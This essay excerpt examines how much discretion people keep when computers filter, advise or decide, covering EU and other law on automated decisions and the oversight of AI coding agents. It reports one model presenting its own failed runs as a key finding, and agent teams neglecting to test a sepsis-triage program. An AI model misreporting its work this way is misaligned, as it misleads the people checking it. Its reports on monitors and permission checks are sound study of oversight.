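| Administering | Mainly exceptions and appeals | None in routine cases | Officials or a court for one case, programmers or legislators for the rule | Weeks to years | Programmers, policy staff or legislators, and sometimes nobody |
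| Advising | Usually all | All on paper, but some may be costly to choose | The person who decides | Before the decision, if they notice | Whoever designed the advice, as far as people follow it |

The table doesn't give a single ranking of the roles, because a filter can leave caseworkers full choice over a few cases, while advice can leave them formal choice over every case but little in practice. Suppose caseworkers would disagree with the housing program on 200 of 1,000 claims. One office uses the program as a filter that pays 900 claims automatically and sends the other 100 to caseworkers, who can set any award. Another office uses it to advise on all 1,000 claims, and its caseworkers overrule it in 20% of the disagreements, so they change 40 awards.

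If the filter picks its 100 claims at random, they will include about 20 of the disagreements, and caseworkers will change those awards. If it picks doubtful claims, they might include 60 disagreements, and caseworkers would change 60 awards. Which office leaves caseworkers more influence therefore depends on how well the filter finds the claims they would decide differently.

Whether a person sees the claim matters too, not just the number of changed awards. A family with unusual circumstances might prefer a caseworker who sees every claim but usually defers to the computer, because the filter might never send their claim to a person. Combining the measures into one score would hide this choice, just as adding up the digits in Danaher's codes would hide which stage an algorithm had taken over.

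Some comparisons are still clear. Suppose a program pays 900 claims automatically and advises caseworkers on the other 100. If the caseworkers' judgment prevails in only 20% of their disagreements with the program, they have less discretion than in either office.

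## When does the law treat the computer as the decider?

The main laws use words such as "solely" and "meaningful", and leave regulators and courts to work out what a person must do for a decision to count as human. They set no minimum percentage of cases in which caseworkers must overrule a program, so an office that has measured this percentage still doesn't know whether the law will treat its caseworkers as the ones deciding.

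### Article 22, phrase by phrase

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assessed people's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond courts. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

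In practice this right works as a ban. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody invokes it. The ban applies only if a case meets three conditions.

There must be a *decision*, a word the GDPR doesn't define. The Court reads it broadly enough to include a calculated probability. It might also include a filter's choice of what to show someone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers this possible for social media feeds. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) mention in particular content that can have serious consequences for the person who sees it.

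Article 22's ban applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, addressed how much human involvement takes a decision outside the ban in guidelines it first adopted in 2017. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that a decision still falls under Article 22 if employees merely rubber-stamp automatic profiles. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data.

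The decision must also have *legal or similarly significant effects*. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, because it changes what someone is entitled to. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then provide safeguards, including a way for the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

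Article 22 therefore doesn't apply if a caseworker properly considers a housing award before the office pays it. It does apply if the program pays the award and a caseworker looks at it only when the family objects. The office then needs one of the exceptions, and would probably rely on a statute that authorises automatic awards. Article 22 doesn't cover automatic devices such as the office's thermostat, because they don't make decisions about individuals.

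### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong.

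SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only advised its clients, who made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to intervene, so OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be a decision.

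The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term and that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low.

The Court was also worried about a gap in the law. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to give. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the company that knows how the score was calculated. In a later case, which Rijo describes, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually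 applied. They must also take any claim of trade secrecy to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

The judgment moves the legal line between advising and deciding. A loan officer may have full authority to lend to someone with a low score, but the legal test now also depends on whether the officer's bank does so in practice. The legal status of SCHUFA's score therefore depends on its clients' behaviour. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and as advice at a bank that often doesn't. SCHUFA might not know how closely a given bank follows its scores.

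"Almost all cases" is also weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because loan officers might have refused many of the same applicants without seeing the score, just as judges might have made many of the same bail decisions without a tool's advice. The Court didn't have to work out how many, because it relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court also relied on that account to settle the least obvious point, whether a score is a decision at all.

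The judgment's reach is less clear when one organisation both calculates the score and uses it. The Court described the gap in the law as a problem in cases with three parties. A housing office that runs its own scoring program doesn't have this gap, because it can explain both the score and the award. But the broad meaning of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, so the office couldn't safely assume that its scores are only advice.

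The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had serious doubts because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

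### Uber's suspended drivers

In SCHUFA's case, people at the banks were involved between the score and the refusal. The Dutch data protection authority found no such human involvement when it investigated how Uber suspended drivers.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. It went to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts if the ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automatic decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

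CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains how the deactivations met the conditions of Article 22. They were automated decisions because no human took part in them, and they significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

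These replies differ in how much they could help Uber. If people really did review the permanent deactivations, the most serious part of the finding would no longer hold. How short the suspensions were bears on whether they were significant, but a driver who can't work for even a few days may miss a rent payment. The number of drivers matters least to whether Uber broke the rule, because Article 22 protects each person separately, but it is more relevant to the size of the fine. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 1.78 billion euros, which is 4% of Uber's worldwide turnover of about 44.5 billion, so the regulator imposed a little under half the maximum.

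The regulator found no human involvement, so the case gives little guidance on how much would have been enough. Recruitment may provide a better test. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI, as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National regulators that choose to join will examine how employers use automated screening tools, and whether employers respect applicants' rights under Article 22 and their right of access to information.

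Employers will often be able to show that a recruiter made the final choice. But recruiters in the micro1 experiment also had the final choice, and they still ignored applicants who had skipped the AI interview. A regulator applying the SCHUFA reasoning to a case like that could well conclude that the software had already decided the outcome for those applicants.

The law may change before regulators finish this work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that an organisation may make a decision by automated means alone even if a human could have made it. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member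 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they would next negotiate with the other EU institutions.

### Other ways to draw the line

The legal test varies by jurisdiction and regulator. Britain and California define what a person must do, Canada starts from how much harm a decision could cause, and the US drug regulator considers whether a professional can check the computer's reasoning.

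| Rule | What it asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Did the decision rest solely on automated processing? | A ban, with exceptions |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Was there meaningful human involvement? | If not, duties to inform people and allow a challenge |
| California's privacy rules | Did technology replace, or substantially replace, a human decision? | If so, notice, access and usually a way to opt out |
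| Canada's federal directive | How large is the decision's likely impact? | At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision |
| US guidance on clinical software | Can a health professional independently review the basis of the advice? | If not, regulation as a medical device |

The British rules replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. This makes explicit what EU regulators had read into the word "solely". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.

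As Rijo explains, British law now permits significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, except where sensitive data are involved. A company that automatically suspended British drivers might comply by telling them about the decision and offering a prompt human review. British law therefore relies more on human review after the decision, and a driver could lose income while waiting for it.

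California's rules apply to businesses, not public agencies, and cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Under the rules, a technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

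Suppose a landlord's software rejects 200 tenants a week, and an employee who may reverse any rejection looks at each name for ten seconds. The landlord would probably fail the Californian test, because the employee has the necessary authority but hasn't reviewed the other information. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance because its output is a key factor, but the regulator dropped those words. Businesses in California can therefore rely heavily on a score without triggering these duties, if a qualified person really reviews each case. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score might still count as a decision.

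Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in federal agencies' decisions when the likely impact is greater. An agency answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, for decisions that have little impact and are easily reversed, to level IV, for very serious and irreversible ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV a person must intervene at specific points and make the final decision, and staff must complete training on the system.

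This avoids spending officials' time on trivial cases, but it gives whoever fills in the questionnaire some influence over the result. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum score. An agency that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality, gets a 15% reduction in its score. A system with a raw score of 55% could therefore drop to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The precautions may well make the system safer, but they don't make wrong decisions easier to reverse for the people affected.

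The US Food and Drug Administration faces a different problem, because a doctor nearly always makes the formal decision. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on it. MYCIN, which could show the rules behind its advice on infections, offered the kind of explanation this condition seems to require.

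The agency's 2022 guidance on applying the statute generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of one specific recommendation. Under the January 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This makes medical sense, since adding inappropriate options to a list helps nobody. But it removes a small prompt for doctors to choose, so the safeguard depends even more on whether they read the basis for the advice. The statute's test is whether they can review that basis, which is easier to establish than whether they do.

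### Three objections to adding a person

All of these rules give some weight to a person who could catch the computer's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. They defer to bad advice because of automation bias, and often make results worse when they override the algorithm.

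Green also argued that ineffective oversight can itself do harm. If an agency can answer every criticism of a faulty program by pointing to the official who signs off on the program's decisions, it may adopt programs it would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the program can both blame the official.

Much of the evidence on advice supports Green's first claim, including the study in which nearly 70% of bail judges chose their overrides no better than at random. But hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had independent information, resisted wrong scores, so the claim is better as a default assumption than as a general law. The second claim is harder to test because nobody can observe which programs agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human oversight.

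He proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would stop an agency from adding a human reviewer merely to satisfy a rule. However, it could delay useful programs, and a small agency may struggle to run the necessary experiments.

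Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price complain instead in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that laws often add a person without saying what the person is for. They call one version of this the MABA-MABA trap, after the nickname for Fitts's list. Lawmakers notice something machines do badly, add a human who does it well, and expect the strengths of both. But the combination can have new weaknesses, such as a reviewer getting too bored to notice errors.

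They list several jobs the person might have. In a housing office, a caseworker could correct wrong awards, keep payments going when the program fails, or give reasons that make an award legitimate. The caseworker could also treat claimants with respect, take responsibility, slow the process down, or help claimants deal with the system. These jobs need different conditions. Correcting awards takes time and independent information. A caseworker who is patient and has a telephone could help claimants through the process well without any power to change the award.

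This weakens Green's objection in some cases, because a person who can't improve a program's accuracy may still be worth having if the aim is to let claimants explain themselves to someone. It strengthens the objection in others, because making a caseworker legally responsible for awards without giving them time to check any only provides someone to blame. If an agency states the person's job in advance, it is at least possible to test whether they are doing it.

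Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser ask in *Strange Loops* (2019) whether it matters if people only appear to be involved in a decision. They distinguish apparent from actual human involvement, which gives four combinations.

| | A person really decides | A computer really decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to decide** | A caseworker weighs a claim and signs the letter | A program sets the award and prints a caseworker's signature on the letter |
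| **A computer seems to decide** | Hidden staff write the replies of a supposedly automatic service | A camera and a database produce a speeding fine |

The mismatches harm people even when the outcome is right. A claimant who sees a caseworker's signature may assume someone has considered her unusual circumstances, and not bother to object. Someone who thinks they are dealing only with software may reveal things they would never tell a stranger. Brennan-Marquez and his colleagues also think mismatches make automation harder to govern, because the public can't sensibly debate how much automation to allow without knowing where it is being used.

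Uber's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders, including individual drivers, to tell which combination applies. Uber says its policies include human reviews, but the regulator found that software alone made the deactivation decisions. PPC Land also reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them.

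### What would make review real?

Defenders of human review can accept most of this and reply that organisations have rarely given reviewers a fair chance. The Working Party wanted reviewers to have authority, competence and access to all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance, as described by PPC Land, requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it. California also requires reviewers to understand the output, and Canada requires training for staff who work with high-impact systems.

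None of these rules specifies how long a review must take, though that may be the easiest thing for an inspector to check. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software flags 1,000 drivers a week, and a proper review, including a call to the driver, takes 20 minutes. The company needs 333 hours of review a week, or about nine full-time staff. If it employs only two, who work 75 hours a week between them, they have four and a half minutes for each driver. Even if they have formal authority over the decisions, they will not have time to call most drivers.

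Time and authority allow reviewers to find errors but don't prove that they do. The rate of reversals, like an override rate, can't show this on its own. The company could test the reviewers by adding 50 cases that it knows the program got wrong, without telling them which ones they are. If they catch 40, the review is a substantial check on the program, but if they catch only 5, it is mostly a formality, even when every reviewer has completed the training.

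A test of this kind would also give Green the evidence he wants before an agency relies on oversight. He and the defenders of review disagree mainly about what to do when reviewers fail the test. The defenders would give reviewers more time and better information, then test them again, which seems reasonable once or twice. If reviewers still miss most of the errors, the organisation would do better to stop using the program, or to admit that the computer decides and move its staff to appeals, where the person affected can tell them what the program missed.

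## Which roles do AI agents play?

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as searching files or running programs, to reach a goal someone has set. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, and the agent's role can change several times before it finishes. Agents are therefore harder to review than the award program, where a reviewer knows what to check because the program does the same job on every claim.

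### One coding task, four roles

Suppose the housing office's award program counts the pay a claimant receives each month, so awards to people paid weekly fall in any month with five paydays. The office wants to change this, and a programmer asks a coding agent to make the program spread weekly pay evenly over the year.

The agent starts by filtering the project's 3,000 files to find the relevant code. It searches for "income", which appears in 140 files, and opens 12 of them. The program that prints letters to claimants also calculates their income, but its code uses the word "earnings", so the agent never opens it. Claimants would get the right payment and a letter stating the wrong amount. The programmer could find the file the agent missed with a search of their own, but nothing in the agent's work would prompt them to try.

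Next, the agent edits the code and runs the project's tests. One test checks that someone who earns 175 a week gets an award of 320.83. The agent's first version treats every month as four weeks and produces 350, so the test fails. The agent switches to a twelfth of the year's pay, and the test passes. This is feedback control, and it depends on the test being right, just as a thermostat depends on its thermometer. If whoever wrote the test had put 350, the agent would have stopped at its first version. As long as a person chose the tests, the programmer gives up little discretion by leaving these corrections to the agent, but an agent that also writes the tests sets its own target.

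The office also has permission rules for the agent, which may read files and run tests, must ask before installing software, and may never open the live payment records. Software applies these rules to each action the agent attempts, and the result is binding. The software is therefore administering, although its cases are commands instead of claimants.

In the last step, the agent only advises. It presents the finished change with a short summary, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects it.

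| Step | Role | Feedback | What the programmer can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the code | Filtering | None about files it missed | Whether to search again themselves |
| Editing and testing | Automatic control | Test results, within seconds or minutes | The tests, if a person writes them |
| Checking permissions | Administering | Only if someone notices a bad rule | The rules, and any action that needs approval |
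| Presenting the change | Advising | The programmer's response | Whether to accept, edit or reject it |

The office might call this "AI-assisted programming with human approval", which describes only the last step. If the office later let the agent release any change that passed the tests, it would probably start calling the agent autonomous, even though the first three steps, including the search that missed the letters, would not have changed.

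The programmer's instruction matters too. If they had asked only for "a fairer monthly income for people paid weekly", the agent would have had to choose how to calculate it. Citron called such choices rulemaking when programmers made them, but here the programmer might not notice the choice.

### Scales that grade the user's role

Several researchers have proposed levels for agents, as engineers did for earlier machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

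Their scale has five levels, each named after what the user does. The table applies them to the change in the award program, assuming the programmer has not said which method to use.

| Level | User's role | Who settles how to spread weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer, who plans the work and asks for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Either, but the programmer can edit the plan or take over at any time |
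| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks what the programmer prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, which asks only if it is stuck or the action needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent, while the programmer can read its log or switch it off |

For this decision, the programmer loses most of their discretion between levels 3 and 4. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a report. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. They recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that users may start to rubber-stamp the agent's choices, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The choice between two ways of averaging pay, for example, could easily look like a technical detail.

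Organisations have begun to use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that names its levels after the AI's role, whereas Feng's scale names them after the user's. The two are easy to confuse because both have a "consultant" level. In Morris's scale, it is level 2, where the AI does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. In Feng's, it is level 3, where the agent leads and the person answers its questions. A manager who approved a "consultant-level" agent without naming the scale could get nearly the opposite of what they expected.

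The scales also differ on what raises an agent's level. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent could still have to consult its user before every action. The coding task supports Feng and colleagues' view, because the office could run the same agent at any of the five levels by changing its settings and instructions. The agent's capability matters more for judging whether a high level is wise.

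The coding agent fits more than one level on both scales. On Feng's scale, the programmer is close to an observer during the search and the tests, an approver when the agent needs permission to install software, and perhaps a collaborator at the end if they rewrite part of the code. On Morris's scale, the agent looks like a consultant because it waits for a request, but it does the whole job alone, which suggests a higher level. Feng's scale is more useful if the office grades each step separately.

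Feng's levels also need to specify who the user is, because Feng and colleagues count an AI agent as a user if it makes the initial request. An agent could therefore be at level 4 with another agent as its approver and no person involved.

The paper's proposed test of autonomy is less convincing. An evaluator would first have the agent attempt a task alone, then allow more user involvement in each round until it succeeded. An agent that succeeded alone would be at level 5, and one that first succeeded when it could consult a user would be at level 3. But an agent may need help because it is weak, even if its developer gave users very little say. The test would therefore mix an agent's capability with its design, which the rest of the paper treats separately.

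### How often people say no

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can have the approver's role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A plan would include choices such as how to average weekly pay, while a typical permission request might be for a command to run the tests. People may therefore use their discretion mainly where they have a real choice to make. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

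Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. Planted errors could similarly test the people who review driver suspensions.

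An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to only 943, or 89.6%. A full comparison would also need the share of safe commands that each blocks, because a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous one.

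The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live payment system. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer interruptions. But neither point easily explains why the testers got worse during a session, since they had just as little to lose at the start.

Many users had already given up much of this choice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

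In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, and if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking them. For users who keep the default, a program now makes a decision that users almost always answered with yes. Anthropic designs the check and gains most of the discretion over the rule, although customers can add actions that it must always block. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

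### What changes with experience

As people get used to an agent, they let it run without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

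These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. No level on Feng's scale fits the second user well. A level 4 agent might wait for approval, but this agent doesn't. Level 5 doesn't fit either, because it rules out the user stopping the agent and redirecting it. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 is closer because it gives the user a right of veto, but this agent doesn't pause to give the user time to object.

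The figures do not show that experience itself changes people. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and some of the rise may come from users changing the product's default at the time, which was to ask about every action. The 9% interruption rate also does not show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

The study offers some support for Feng's view that autonomy is separate from capability. The time that agents worked without stopping rose smoothly across model releases, instead of jumping with each better model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic saw a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. As evidence, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

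Newer models are considerably better, but a model that succeeds half the time can be worth running for hours only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. If models can work alone for longer than people let them, that is a reason to interrupt them less during the work, but it is little evidence of how much checking the result needs.

Almost all the available figures on approval and interruption are about one product and come from the company that sells it. People may behave differently with agents that book travel or answer customers, where they can't run a test to check the work.

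### How much checking the finished work needs

Epoch AI, a research group, provides a better guide to checking. It gave agents its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

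The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task, while at 65% a person would have had to correct or reject every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could have mistaken the failures for a real finding.

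*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

A higher score reduces a reviewer's time by less than it reduces the number of failures, because the reviewer still has to check every requirement to find them. Suppose a piece of work has 100 requirements, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one and ten minutes to fix each failure. If the agent meets 65% of the requirements, checking takes 200 minutes and fixing takes 350, for a total of 550. If a better model meets 80%, checking still takes 200 minutes and fixing takes 200, for a total of 400. The number of failures falls by 43%, but the total time falls by only 27%.

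People can stop checking every output only when an agent does a task reliably enough that occasional samples suffice. Epoch had dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. These results come from one organisation. The test banned help, which makes it a good measure of what an agent can deliver when nobody intervenes, but the models might have done better with a colleague to answer questions.

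### When nobody in the team checks

An office could try to save the reviewer's time by having agents check each other. However, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents behaved less ethically than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

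In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in exchange for a lower cost, a decision a hospital would presumably want to make itself.

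Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of nine, with a manager dividing the job among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How well a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

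Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

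This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. The AI model that identified these behaviours from the agents' transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced which behaviours it identified. The behaviours also explained the gap much less well in the news task.

Having agents approve each other's parts was not a reliable remedy, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file in it.

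That lead had the permission and the practical ability to correct the whole program, while an ordinary reviewer could only send back one part. People who supervise agents can have the same problem as the reviewer. If eight agents each made part of the change to the award program, a programmer could approve all eight parts and still not notice that the letters stated the wrong amount. Someone would have to run the complete program on a few real claims, compare each payment with its letter, and have the authority to correct either one.

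## Which decisions suit a computer?

The housing office could give the same decision to a caseworker, an award program or an AI agent. The right choice depends partly on the decision, and researchers have been sorting decisions for this purpose since offices first used computers.

### From routine to novel

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). A decision is programmed if it comes up so regularly that an organisation has a set procedure for it, and non-programmed if it is new or important enough to need fresh thought. Working out a routine housing award is programmed, even if a clerk does it with a rulebook and no computer. Deciding how to rehouse 300 families after a town's first serious flood is non-programmed.

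In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), Gorry and Scott Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", which refer more to the problem and less to the computer. They counted a problem as fully structured only if people have procedures for noticing it, designing possible solutions and choosing one. The routine award meets all three conditions. The flood case is mostly unstructured, but a computer could still check which empty flats have enough bedrooms for each family.

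*An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* tested a narrower part of the scheme on MBA students and firmly supported the assumption that different types of system need different kinds of information. It did not test whether computers make structured decisions better than people do.

Under both schemes, the structure of a decision can change. For example, the Dutch legislature turned an unstructured decision into a structured one when it wrote detailed rules for student grants and chose which facts to ignore.

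Cummings sorts tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. She took three categories (skills, rules and knowledge) from the engineer Jens Rasmussen and added expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown as long without one.

| Category | Two examples | What Cummings would give the computer |
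|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping an aircraft on course; driving a mining truck along a fixed route | The whole task, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Running a nuclear reactor's routine controls; planning the quickest route | Possibly the whole task, if people have tested the rules well |
| Knowledge | Choosing where to land after both engines fail; choosing drugs for high blood pressure | Organising and filtering the information |
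| Expertise | Judging an unfamiliar set of aircraft faults; diagnosing a puzzling illness | A supporting part |

The housing award falls under rules, and the flood falls under knowledge or expertise, but one event can involve several categories. When an airliner lost engine power over New York in 2009, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River. The plane was an Airbus A320, which automatically calculates its best gliding speed and adjusts its pitch when it has no engine power. Pilots find this hard to do by hand.

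Cummings wrote in 2014, when 15.8% accuracy was newsworthy for an image-recognition system that learned without labels. She considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers for the time being, but language models now do a good deal of it. Her point about sensors has held up better, because a computer that reasons well will still decide badly if it has the wrong facts, as happened on the 737 MAX with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

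### Moor, Weizenbaum and the limits of competence

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that computers would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". Critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor replied to both sides in 1979 that how competent a computer is at a given task is an empirical question, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew the answer.

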